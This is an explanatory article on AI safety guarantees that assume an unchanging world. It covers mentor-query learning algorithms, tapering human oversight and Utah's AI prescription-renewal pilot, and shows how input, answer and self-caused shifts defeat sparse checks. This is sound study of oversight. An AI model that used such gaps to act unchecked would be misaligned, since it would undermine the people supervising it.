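# Safety guarantees that assume the world stays the same

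## What it means for a safety guarantee to assume an unchanging world

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim that harm or error will stay below some bound if certain assumptions hold. Some guarantees are theorems about learning algorithms. Others are measurements, such as how often the system agrees with human experts, which an operator relies on for cases no expert has reviewed. Both are attractive because nobody can test a system on everything it will encounter in use, and because later good performance cannot make up for some errors, such as a car crash or a fatal dose.

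Safety guarantees nearly always assume stationarity, meaning that the situations, outcomes and correct answers a system meets later come from the same process as those it met under supervision. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the assumptions of machine learning that researchers rarely state. Many of the methods that depend on stationarity also reduce human supervision as learning goes on. Each choice is defensible by itself, but the combination is awkward because hardly anyone is checking the system for most of a long deployment, which is also when any change will probably occur.

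### Horizon, regret and "sublinear"

Most of the theory comes from online learning, the study of systems that have to perform well while they are still learning. The system makes decisions one after another, and the horizon, written T, is the number of decisions the guarantee covers. In the safety work, the system can usually ask a mentor what to do. The mentor is a person or policy, also called an advisor, demonstrator or expert. A query is one request to the mentor or one human check of a case.

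Regret is how much worse the system does over the horizon than a reference policy. In standard online learning, the reference is the best fixed policy in hindsight. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the mentor instead. The mentor and the system each run for T steps from the same starting state, and regret is the mentor's total expected reward minus the system's. The separate runs matter when mistakes are permanent. Suppose the first action leads either to high reward forever or to low reward forever. An agent that lands in the low-reward state can make no further mistakes, because no action there makes any difference. A comparison that covers only the states the agent visits would therefore add no regret after the first step. Compared with a mentor who reached the high-reward state, the agent's regret is T − 1.

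A quantity is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T. If regret grows like √T, it is 100 after 10,000 decisions and 1,000 after a million, so the total rises tenfold while the average per decision falls from 0.01 to 0.001. That is a good result for a system that recommends films, but a poor one if each unit of regret is a death. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore aim for the total regret, and not just the average, to go to zero as T grows. They treat the payoff of each decision as the chance of getting through it without irreparable harm, and they multiply the payoffs together. By this measure, a system with a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster at each decision has only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand of them.

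Under a bound of this sort, a system can match a careless mentor perfectly and still do harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that where no almost-always-safe mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application altogether. The bound on average regret also improves as T grows, but stationarity has to hold for the whole of T. A pharmacy's rules, for example, may well stay the same for a month but are unlikely to do so for ten years.

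### Why designers want queries to become rare

An agent that asked the mentor about every decision and did as it was told would have no regret, but it would not be very useful. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the agent to become "self-sufficient" as well as to have low regret. They define self-sufficiency as making a number of queries that, like regret, is sublinear in T. Tapering oversight is the general name for supervision whose rate falls towards zero as the system learns. The practical reason for it is that human time is expensive.

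Suppose a pharmacy service receives 1,000 requests a month for repeat prescriptions. A learning system processes each request along with the patient's record, and approves or refuses it. In the first month a pharmacist checks every decision, in the second month half of them, in the third month a third, and so on. The pharmacist makes 83 checks in the twelfth month and about eight in the last month of the tenth year. The pharmacist checks fewer decisions because the system's decisions have matched the pharmacist's month after month, and other patients are waiting.

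Utah has had a similar arrangement since January 2026. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic may use AI to renew prescriptions for common medicines. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic's proposal, included in the agreement, cites clinician workload and a shortage of primary care physicians as reasons for automating. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would call the first stage "control", since the physician can still stop the prescription, and would reserve "oversight" for the later review. Much of the literature uses "oversight" for both.

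The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) makes consistent safety in each phase the condition for starting the next. For a second pilot, in which the company Legion renews psychiatric medicines, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement with physicians over the first 250 requests, then more than 99% over the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements and then at most nine. These thresholds are sensible, and meeting them provides evidence about the requests, patients and medical rules of the months in which physicians counted the disagreements. Applying that evidence to later months requires assuming stationarity, meaning that these conditions stay the same.

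Unlike the checks in the invented pharmacy, those in the Utah design do not fall to zero. A query floor is a minimum rate of human checks that stays in place permanently, however confident the system is. Utah's rate of 5–10% a month would be one if it continued beyond the twelve-month agreement, though the sample might still be small. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports 2,317 requests from January through September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Even if every request became a renewal, a 5–10% sample would be some 13 to 26 cases a month, spread over about 190 medicines. As further safeguards, pharmacists and patients can send any renewal to a physician, and the company says that its software reviews every interaction.

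The pilot has also moved slowly. After five months it was still in its first phase. By then, physicians had agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) found no plans for an independent evaluation after deployment. The state has since begun a review with ten volunteer clinicians.

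### Three kinds of change

Individual outcomes can vary in a stationary process, as long as the overall pattern stays the same. Nonalgorithmic quotes an objection to automatic renewal that Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, gave the Associated Press: "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now." Patients' health changes between renewals, and a good renewal process has to catch that. But if about the same share of patients gets worse every month, in about the same ways, the process is stationary, and the disagreements that physicians record in the supervised months already reflect those changes. Stationarity fails when the share of patients who get worse, or the ways they get worse, shifts substantially.

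The assumption that the world stays the same can fail in more than one way. If x is everything the system can read about a case and y is the right answer, the process that generates the data has two parts: P(x), how often each x occurs, and P(y|x), which answer is right for it.

In an input change, or covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. New kinds of cases arrive, but the right answer to each case stays the same. Suppose the pharmacy service takes on several care homes, whose residents are older and take more medicines. The guarantee may fail even though no rule of medicine has changed, because the system makes more errors on some patients than on others. If its error rate is 1% for younger patients and 10% for older ones, and the share of older patients rises from 10% to 50%, the unchanged system's overall error rate rises from 1.9% to 5.5%.

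In an answer change, or concept shift, the cases stay familiar but the right answers to them change, so P(y|x) changes. Suppose a regulator halves the maximum dose of a common drug for people over 65. Some requests that should have been approved before the change should now be refused, even though their wording is identical, so software that looks for unusual cases will not detect the change. The pharmacist would give the new answer if asked, so regret against the pharmacist starts to rise, but only a query could reveal it. If the pharmacist has not heard of the new rule either, that regret stays at zero while patients take too much of the drug.

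Whether a change counts as an input change or an answer change depends on what the system can read. Suppose kidney disease becomes more common among the patients. If their records include blood tests, that is an input change. If not, the records look the same as before but more of the approvals are wrong, so for this system it is an answer change. Nonalgorithmic reports that researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine found nothing in the public materials on the Utah pilot to show that its system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. They concluded, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

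Self-caused change is change that the system's own actions produce, in the world or in the people it deals with. Papers also call it performative or endogenous shift. In the pharmacy, patients find out which wording gets approval. Someone who was refused after mentioning dizziness tells a friend to write "no side effects". After a while, people with side effects write those words too, so the words no longer indicate what they did during the supervised months. This is an answer change, but self-caused change can also be an input change, for instance if easy approvals draw in people whom other pharmacies have turned away. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports a similar worry that patients with substance use disorders could try to manipulate automated renewal. The pilot excludes controlled substances, which removes the most obvious incentive. According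 to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, and the Office considers harm to typical users unlikely.

Different checking rules protect against different changes. Nonalgorithmic and Becker's both describe Utah's threshold of 250 as applying to each class of medicine, while the agreement itself counts the first 250 patients across the whole system. If the threshold applies to each class, full review starts again whenever the service adds a new one, which protects reasonably well against one kind of input change. Neither reading protects against a change to a dosing rule in a class that has already passed.

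### Where a theorem keeps the assumption

A theorem can assume a stationary world without using the word "stationary", usually because the assumption is in the definitions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell write that the mentor "has a fixed policy", but they let the inputs vary from step to step, even in response to what the agent has done. Their guarantee therefore allows the inputs to change a good deal, but not the mentor's policy. In the 2025 result of Plaut and colleagues, an imaginary adversary picks a mentor policy and a transition function at the outset, and both stay fixed for all T steps. A transition function gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. It is part of the Markov decision process, the standard model of acting over time. Trivedi and colleagues point out that in this model neither the transition function nor the reward depends on the agent's policy. The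 agent's actions can change the state but not the rule by which states follow one another, and patients change that rule when they learn the winning phrase.

| Wording | What it holds fixed | What would break it at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed mentor policy | The mentor's answer to each case | The pharmacist adopts the revised dosing rule |
| A fixed transition function | How the world and its people respond to each action | Patients learn which wording gets approval |
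| A finite list of hypotheses | The truth is one of the candidates that the designers wrote down | A rule comes into force that no candidate describes |
| Exchangeable data | One could shuffle past and future cases without altering their joint probability | The care homes join, and their cases all come late |
| A fixed human goal | What counts as a good outcome | The health service decides that avoiding side effects now matters more than avoiding gaps in treatment |

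The case in the last row is common in practice. Developers of language models train a reward model, a program that scores outputs roughly as people would, then freeze it and optimise the language model for high scores. The scores therefore don't reflect any later changes in what people want.

Unlike the other assumptions, the finite list of hypotheses does not strictly forbid change. A hypothesis can describe a world in which the dosing rule changes in September, if someone thought to include it. More generally, adding the date to the description of each case can restore stationarity, since "Up to 40 mg before September, up to 20 mg after" is a single rule that never changes. But every case in September is then a new kind of case, and what the system learned by August may not apply. The guarantee now has to assume that what held last month holds this month. This may be a more honest assumption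 than that the world stays the same, but it is no easier to guarantee.

### Falling during a run, or lower for longer runs

"The rate of queries goes to zero" can mean that the rate falls during a run, or that it is constant within each run but lower for longer runs. The difference matters a great deal for detecting a change. The pharmacist's rate falls during the run. The checks add up to about 3,100 of 12,000 decisions over one year and about 5,370 of 120,000 over ten, so the total is sublinear. If the pharmacist instead fixed the length of the run in advance and spread the same checks evenly, there would be about 259 a month in a one-year run, or about 45 a month in a ten-year run. In the last month of the ten years, the even schedule has about 45 checks, while the tapering one has eight. But the even schedule also has only about 45 checks in the first month, when the system has learned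 the least, instead of 1,000.

The algorithms in both Plaut papers combine the two patterns. They make some queries at random, with the same probability at every step of the run. In the 2025 version that probability is k/T, where k is the expected number of random queries and T is the number of decisions in the run. With the paper's choice of k, the probability is T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For n = 1, that is 10% over a run of ten thousand decisions and 1% over a run of a hundred million. The algorithms also ask about unfamiliar cases, and these queries become less frequent as fewer cases remain unfamiliar. If the correct answers change late in the run, the change produces no unfamiliar cases, but the random queries continue at the same rate as at the start.

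That holds only if somebody knows T beforehand, and few deployments have a set end date. The usual remedy is the doubling trick, which runs the algorithm over a short horizon, then restarts it with a horizon twice as long, and so on. The bounds still hold, but the rate is no longer constant because it drops with each restart. With n = 1, it halves every time the horizon grows sixteenfold, so oversight of a system that stays in service indefinitely still tapers, in steps.

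## Agents that ask a mentor about unfamiliar cases

An agent can keep human checks rare without giving up safety by asking a mentor for help when a case is unlike anything it has seen before. In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, Plaut and colleagues proved that such an agent can keep its total chance of catastrophe close to the mentor's. They left open whether it could also earn high reward when some moves are irreversible, and in *Safe Learning* Plaut and colleagues showed that it can. The algorithm in *Safe Learning* is short enough to go through line by line to work out how a change in the world would affect it.

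### Reusing the mentor's answers

The agent's payoff at each step is the chance of getting through that step without catastrophe. The agent never observes this payoff, because in the real world people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It therefore learns only from the mentor's answers. If the invented pharmacy ran this algorithm and hospital admissions rose among its patients, the increase would not affect the algorithm.

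Since the agent can't ask about everything, it has to apply the mentor's answer about one case to others. This is safe if we assume local generalization, meaning that an answer that was safe in one situation is probably also safe in a similar one. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a doctor who can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray can probably also ignore a 3.1 mm spot with about the same density and location.

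Formally, each situation is a point in an n-dimensional space. Local generalization requires that if the agent in situation s uses the mentor's answer to another situation s′ instead of the mentor's answer to s, the payoff changes by at most L times the distance between s and s′. The agent doesn't need to know the constant L. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, treating the 3.1 mm spot like the 3 mm one lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.01.

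If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption fails for a description that records size as a plain number. Both papers reply that a better description would place the two spots far apart, which is fair but moves much of the difficulty into the description. The agent needs only a way to compute the distance from the present case to the nearest stored one, not the description itself.

### Why asking rarely can fail even in a stationary world

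Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, every algorithm that asks the mentor a sublinear number of queries does badly in the worst case. If regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, the worst-case regret goes to 1 as the number of time steps T grows, so the mentor never causes a catastrophe and the agent almost certainly does. The published version measures regret on a logarithmic scale, where it grows without limit. The result holds even when the inputs are independent draws from one distribution and the payoffs never change.

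In the proof, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into equal bands. A coin toss for each band decides which of two actions is right there. Both actions are perfectly safe at the edges of a band, and the wrong one becomes riskier towards the middle, as steeply as L allows. A query in one band gives no information about the others, so the agent can only guess in a band without queries, and it guesses wrong about half the time. The number of bands is roughly the square root of the product of T and the number of queries. Most bands therefore never receive a query, but each is still wide enough that a wrong guess carries some risk.

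Suppose L is 1 and the agent makes 10,000 queries in a million steps. There are then 100,000 bands, and each wrong guess has, on average, a 1 in 400,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. With about half a million wrong guesses, the agent has only about a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the number of steps, T, is a trillion and the number of queries again grows as T^(2/3), the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

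Nothing changes during a run in this example, but the agent never catches up because the mentor's policy can be more intricate in longer runs. Both papers therefore restrict the class of policies the mentor might have. One option is to require the class to have a finite VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every combination of answers. Rules of the form "approve up to some dose, refuse above it" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can refuse a small dose and approve a larger one.

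This option also needs smooth inputs. An adversary may choose the distribution of the next input, but can't make any set of inputs more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed baseline distribution. With σ = 1 the inputs follow the baseline, and smaller values give the adversary more freedom. The other option is a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition but allows arbitrary inputs. Even the simple dose limits fail it if doses can take any value. Local generalization is still necessary in both papers, because without it avoiding catastrophe is impossible even with a finite VC dimension and smooth inputs.

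### The algorithm

*Safe Learning* builds its algorithm from an ordinary online learner that expects to hear the right answer after every step. Plaut and colleagues first let this learner hear only a random sample of the answers, then add a test for unfamiliar cases. Their Algorithm 3 is the result for two actions, which could be refusing (0) and approving (1) a prescription. Before the first case, it sets up the following:

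1. The designer supplies the horizon T, the expected number of random queries k and a familiarity threshold ε.
2. The agent replaces the policy class with a finite "cover". Every policy in the class has a stand-in in the cover that differs from it on at most a fraction 1/T of inputs, measured under the baseline distribution.
3. The agent starts with an empty store of answered cases, and gives every policy in the cover the same weight.

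It then repeats these steps for each case:

4. The agent reads the case and adds up the weights of the policies that would approve it. If they hold 90% of the total weight, the agent proposes approval with probability 90% and refusal with probability 10%.
5. The agent searches its store for cases in which the mentor gave the answer it is now proposing. If the nearest is more than ε away, or there is none, the case is unfamiliar.
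6. In an unfamiliar case, the agent queries the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and adds the case and the answer to the store.
7. In a familiar case, the agent does what it proposed.
8. In either situation, with probability k/T, the agent uses the mentor's answer to update the weights. It multiplies the weight of every policy that would have answered differently by 1/e, or about 0.37, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. In a familiar case this takes an extra query.

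The agent thus has two memories, a store that takes in only unfamiliar cases and a set of weights that change only in response to random queries. In a familiar case, the random query comes too late to correct the action, so it can improve only later decisions.

### How many queries the guarantee needs

The settings balance the number of random queries, the number of wrong proposals and the risk that each wrong proposal adds. With T = 1,000,000 and n = 1, the paper's formulas give about 32,000 random queries and a threshold ε of 0.001. They also give about 32 wrong proposals, multiplied by a factor that depends on d, σ and the logarithm of T. A wrong action in a familiar case adds at most 0.001 L to the risk, because the mentor chose the same action for an input within a distance of 0.001. The total risk relative to the mentor is therefore about 0.03 L, times the same factor. If the inputs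 span one unit, filling the store takes only around 1,000 more queries, so nearly all the queries in this example are random.

In general, the number of queries grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table gives only this leading term, without the factors for policy complexity and the spread of the inputs.

| Dimensions n | Queries in 1,000,000 steps | Share of steps | Horizon at which the share reaches 1% |
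|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 32,000 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 10 | about 530,000 | 53% | 10^44 |

Describing a patient surely takes more than ten numbers, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They suggest that an initial set of offline data could improve the bounds considerably.

Regret in a Markov decision process grows with the same power of T, because an agent with a small total risk of going astray also has a small expected loss at each later step. The paper proves that regret is at most T + 1 times the total risk. For n = 1, the leading term is about 32,000 units of reward out of a possible million. For n = 10, it is about 530,000 before the other factors are included, so the guarantee rules out very little at that horizon.

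The earlier algorithm in *Avoiding Catastrophe* needs more queries, about 100,000 for n = 1 and 720,000 for n = 10. It relies on a result from Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, that k random queries limit regret to the order of T²/k² if k is large enough. With 32,000 queries in a million steps, that bound is about 1,000 wrong proposals before logarithmic factors, compared with 32 in *Safe Learning*. *Safe Learning* improves the bound by using the assumption that one policy in the class agrees with the mentor at every step. A change in the mentor's policy breaks that assumption, so the better bound depends more heavily on stationarity.

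### New kinds of cases

The algorithm handles input change well. Suppose the care homes join the pharmacy, and the agent proposes to approve a request from a resident who takes twelve medicines. Its nearest stored approval is for someone who takes five, so the case is unfamiliar and the agent asks the pharmacist. The pharmacist refuses, and the agent stores the refusal.

When a similar resident sends a request, the weights may still lead the agent to propose approval, because it doesn't update them every time it asks about an unfamiliar case. But the agent compares a proposed approval only with stored approvals, and the nearest of those is still far away, so it asks the mentor again. It keeps asking about such residents until it proposes the right answer or has stored an approval close by. The familiarity test can therefore protect patients in a new region even while the weights are wrong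 there.

The protection has a price in queries, and it covers only differences that show up in the records.

### Familiar cases with new answers

In Plaut and colleagues' model of avoiding catastrophe, the mentor's policy is fixed but the payoffs can vary from step to step. A familiar drug could therefore become more dangerous and the theorem would still hold, as long as local generalization does. The agent's guarantee would then be relative to a mentor who prescribes as before.

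Suppose the pharmacist immediately adopts the halved dose limit for people over 65, which falls from 40 mg to 20 mg. A request then arrives for 30 mg for a patient in this group. The weights favour approval and the store contains many approvals of almost identical requests, so the agent treats the case as familiar and approves it. The algorithm has no step that checks whether those earlier approvals are out of date.

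Both parts of the proof now fail. The count of wrong proposals depended on some policy in the class having agreed with the mentor throughout, and a policy that ignores the date can't agree with both rules. The limit on the harm from each mistake depended on the mentor still giving the stored answers. If those answers have changed, the harm from a wrong approval can be much greater than L × ε, and in the worst case the approval makes catastrophe certain.

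The random checks do reach these requests. The rule for updating the weights determines how long the agent takes to act on them, although neither paper derives this delay. Suppose the mentor's policy switches at step t₀ and the mix of cases stays the same. Let q be the chance of a random check and c the share of cases in which the old and new policies give different answers.

- Before the switch, the random checks penalise the new policy about q × c × t₀ times and the old policy never.
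- After the switch, they penalise only the old policy. By step t they have done so about q × c × (t − t₀) times.
- Each penalty multiplies a weight by 1/e. The weight of the new policy divided by that of the old is therefore about e^(q × c × (t − 2t₀)).

This ratio is below 1 until t = 2t₀, so after the switch the old policy keeps more weight than the new one for about as long as it had been correct. If the switch comes in the second half of the run, the old policy usually stays ahead to the end. A compromise policy, such as a limit of 30 mg, doesn't overtake it sooner. Until step 2t₀, the old answer has been right for longer than the new one in every affected case, so no policy that ignores the date has fewer expected penalties than the old policy.

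More frequent checks don't make the turning point come sooner either, because they speed up the evidence for the old rule before the switch as much as the evidence for the new rule after it. The size of the penalty cancels in the same way, so the result also applies to the algorithm in *Avoiding Catastrophe*, which uses milder penalties.

In a run of a million steps with n = 1, for example, q is about 3.2%. Suppose the rule changes at step 200,000 and the change affects 5% of requests. On average, a random check first contradicts the old rule about 630 requests later. By step 400,000 the pharmacist has contradicted it about 316 times, and the agent has still given the old answer in nearly all of the 10,000 affected cases. The checks are frequent enough to reveal the change almost at once, but the agent is slow to adapt because the algorithm adds each contradiction to a total in which the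 200,000 steps under the old rule count as much as recent ones.

When the weights finally change enough, the agent begins to propose refusals in places where its store contains only approvals. Those proposals count as unfamiliar, so the agent asks the pharmacist many questions in a short time, roughly 200,000 steps late. Afterwards the store contains both approvals and refusals in those places, so the familiarity test accepts either answer.

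Restarting the algorithm shortens the delay. If the designer doesn't know T and uses the doubling trick, each restart wipes the weights and the store. The agent then gives the old answer for at most about t₀/3 after the switch, rather than t₀. This protection is a side effect of restarting, and the agent must relearn everything each time. Deliberate forgetting involves a similar tradeoff.

None of this contradicts Russo and colleagues. Their adversary may change the losses at every step, but they measure regret against the best fixed action in hindsight, and each "action" in these algorithms is a whole policy. At step 400,000, even the best fixed policy has been wrong about the affected cases for half the time, so an agent can match it and still have made 10,000 mistakes. Dynamic regret would count those mistakes, because it is measured against a reference that may change at every step. According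 to *Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (2025), modified versions of this kind of weighting can keep dynamic regret sublinear if the reference doesn't change too often, though the learner there gets feedback in every round. In content moderation, Russo and colleagues' example of scarce human review, the right answer for a familiar post probably changes whenever the platform revises its rules.

### Adding the date

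Adding the date to each case turns the old and new dose limits into one fixed policy. If the class includes that policy, the weights adapt quickly after the change, because no earlier case counted against it. But adding the date causes a problem with the distances.

The query bound in *Safe Learning* includes the diameter of the inputs (the largest distance between any two cases in the run) raised to the power n. When the date is a coordinate, the first and last cases get further apart as the run gets longer, so the diameter grows in proportion to T. The bound then exceeds T and no longer limits the number of queries.

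Suppose the pharmacy describes each request by the dose, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the date in years, so that n = 2. Over ten years and 120,000 requests, the paper's formula sets the familiarity threshold at about 0.02. On the date axis that is about a week, so every stored answer becomes unfamiliar after that time. Up to roughly 24,000 cases, or a fifth of all requests, can be unfamiliar to one another. Over a hundred years the threshold shrinks to between three and four days, and the maximum rises to about 94% of requests. Asking the mentor again every week does protect against an answer change, but only because supervision never tapers off.

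The designer could instead measure the date as a fraction of the whole run, which stops the diameter from growing. But then the last request under the old rule and the first under the new one are only about 1/T apart, even though their right answers differ. For local generalization to hold across that gap, L has to grow in proportion to T. The regret bound is proportional to L, so this change removes the growth from the number of queries but adds it to the regret. Smoothness also fails, because each request arrives on a known date and no baseline distribution can give every one of T dates a probability above 1/T, so 1/σ is at least T.

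Knowing the time can help in other settings. In *Optimal control of the future via prospective learning with control* (2025), three standard reinforcement learning algorithms reached zero regret on a one-dimensional foraging task when they knew the time. Without it, they levelled off at a worse result however long they ran. Those algorithms learn from rewards, which the agent in *Safe Learning* doesn't use. Knowing the time also helps only if the past contains some information about when the answers change, and a regulator's decision to halve a dose may have no precedent.

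### Limits and later work

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The agent has to compute distances perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs and call such detectors a major open problem. In *Avoiding Catastrophe* they add that nobody knows whether standard detectors measure distance in a space where local generalization holds. The agent also has to observe its situation fully and know the policy class in advance.

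Plaut and colleagues also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because computing the cover takes so much computation. The bound they quote allows a cover of up to (41T)^d policies over T steps. For a million steps, that is 41 million policies if d = 1 and more than 10^76 if d = 10, and the agent would have to update them one by one. Better algorithms might avoid listing the policies, but they would still assume that the mentor's policy is fixed.

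Some experimental evidence supports asking when uncertain. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) reports work by Trinh, Plaut and others at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. They tested whether asking for help prevents goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new environment. The answer was "mostly yes", but current methods had "substantial weaknesses". Because the danger comes from new environments, the result bears more on input change than on answer change.

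*Learning When to Stop* (2026) relaxes the assumption of a fixed transition function. It bounds the regret of an imitator that can stop, or hand over to the expert, when the dynamics of its environment shift arbitrarily. The bound does not cover changes in what the expert would do.

A mentor may also be too expensive or impractical at scale. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) proposes an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act. The agent starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs, and it learns only where it can be sure that a mistake won't be catastrophic. The analysis assumes the inputs come from a fixed distribution. The agent also has no mentor who could tell it that the right answer has changed.

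Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian methods because of the computation they require, but thought it premature to abandon them. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a Bayesian agent that hands control to a mentor when its own models predict too much risk.

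## Agents that ask when their models disagree

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of weighted hypotheses and adjusts the weights as evidence arrives. It can ask the mentor whenever the hypotheses it still takes seriously disagree about what to do, so unlike the agents of Plaut and colleagues, it doesn't need to measure how similar a case is to earlier ones. As the evidence rules out more hypotheses, disagreements become rarer and the agent asks less often. How well it copes with a changing world depends on whether any of its hypotheses describe the change, and on whether a hypothesis can regain weight after evidence has counted against it.

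### Delegating to avoid traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) begins with the problem of irreversible mistakes. In its example, an agent has two actions. One earns a reward of 1 every time, and the other leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. The agent can find out which action is which only by risking the trap, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of the two possible worlds.

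The agent can avoid traps by delegating, which means letting a mentor choose the action. The mentor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state must have a probability above some number ε of taking an optimal action. Even a mentor who acts at random can meet the second condition if there are no traps, so the agent can't delegate everything and expect to do well.

The agent has N hypotheses, and one of them has to be true. Each combines a transition function with a mentor policy, and both depend only on the current state and action, so no hypothesis describes a change unless the state itself records it. The algorithm works as follows:

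1. The agent gives all N hypotheses the same weight.
2. At regular intervals it draws one hypothesis at random, according to the weights, and starts following the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
3. Before each action, it checks every remaining hypothesis. If the mentor would never take the action under one of them, the action might lead to a trap, so the agent delegates.
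4. After each step, it multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to what happened, and rescales the weights.
5. It sets the weight of any hypothesis below a threshold η to zero.

The threshold lets the agent act even when there is a small chance that the action is unsafe. It also limits the number of delegations, because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, and each delegation reduces that uncertainty, on average, by at least an amount proportional to η × ε.

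Here the discount factor γ makes a reward count for less the later it arrives, which gives an effective horizon of about 1/(1−γ) steps. With suitable settings, the bound on delegations grows as (1−γ)^(−1/4) and the bound on total regret as (1−γ)^(−3/4). If the effective horizon goes from 10,000 steps to 100 million, the bound on delegations rises tenfold and the bound on average regret per step falls to a tenth.

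These rates omit large factors. If the unspecified constant in the bound is 1, then with ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the regret bound exceeds the largest possible regret until the effective horizon passes about 28 million steps. The invented pharmacy would take over 2,000 years to receive that many requests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, acknowledged in *New paper* (2019) that these models "still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions". It presented them as a step towards a theory of human-supervised learning with safety guarantees.

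### A discarded hypothesis stays discarded

Suppose an agent at the pharmacy has two hypotheses about a drug: either 1% of patients get a certain side effect, or 3% do. The drug isn't a trap in either case, but at 3% an alternative would be better. The true rate is 1%, and the threshold η is also set at 1%. After about 500 patients have taken the drug, the weight of the 3% hypothesis has typically fallen below η, so the agent sets that weight to zero.

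Years later, another medicine that interacts with the drug comes into wide use, and the rate of side effects rises to 3%. The discarded hypothesis is now true, but the agent updates weights by multiplying them, so a weight of zero stays at zero. It will prescribe the drug forever. A Bayesian agent that never discarded a hypothesis would recover, though slowly. If the rate had been 1% for 10,000 patients, it would take about 7,000 more patients at 3% to make the two weights equal.

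The mentor can't correct the mistake either. Once only one hypothesis remains, the agent never delegates again, because the mentor might always take the action that is optimal under that hypothesis.

Kosoy's algorithm lets the agent return to discarded hypotheses only if something happens that every remaining hypothesis rules out completely. The update then divides by zero, and the agent may do anything, such as going back to equal weights. No such event occurs in this example, because side effects also occur at a rate of 1%.

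A single observation can also eliminate a hypothesis, even without a threshold. Suppose one hypothesis says that the pharmacist never approves 30 mg for a patient over 65. One such approval under the old dose limit reduces that hypothesis's weight to zero, so it is no longer available when the limit falls to 20 mg. Kosoy proves that the agent discards the true hypothesis with probability at most η × (N−1), but the proof assumes that the same hypothesis is true throughout.

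### Acting on the lowest estimate

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an agent that never sets a hypothesis's weight to zero just because that weight is low. The agent, called the imitator, only tries to act as its mentor would and doesn't maximise rewards, so its hypotheses are models of the mentor. It learns in a single run, whereas earlier theory on imitation covered environments that restart after each attempt.

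At each step, the imitator ranks the models by their current weight. It takes a model seriously if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it. Suppose α is 0.1 and four models have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. The 0.30 model passes, but the 0.08 model would need a weight of at least 0.098. The imitator takes only the first two models seriously. A smaller α could let in more models.

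The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives that action. Suppose one model gives approval 90% and refusal 10%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator approves on its own with probability 60%, refuses on its own with probability 10%, and asks the mentor with the remaining 30%. If both models gave approval 60% and refusal 40%, no probability would remain, and the imitator would choose at random in those proportions without asking, because the models agree on how unpredictable the mentor is.

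As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action without querying than the mentor would be to take it. If we include the actions the mentor takes when queried, each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as under the mentor, where θ is the query probability. These factors multiply over a run, but θ shrinks as the models come to agree. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that an event that is unlikely enough under the mentor stays unlikely under the imitator. The bound is loose because it falls only as a power of the logarithm of the event's probability under the mentor.

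The true model stays in the set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's prior weight (its weight before any evidence). Cohen and colleagues therefore advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. Designers have to estimate w because they don't know which model is true, and the paper gives no general guidance on how.

The result about unlikely events also requires that neither the environment nor the mentor reacts to who chose the earlier actions. A pharmacist whose judgement declined for lack of practice would violate this condition.

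### The travel agency experiment

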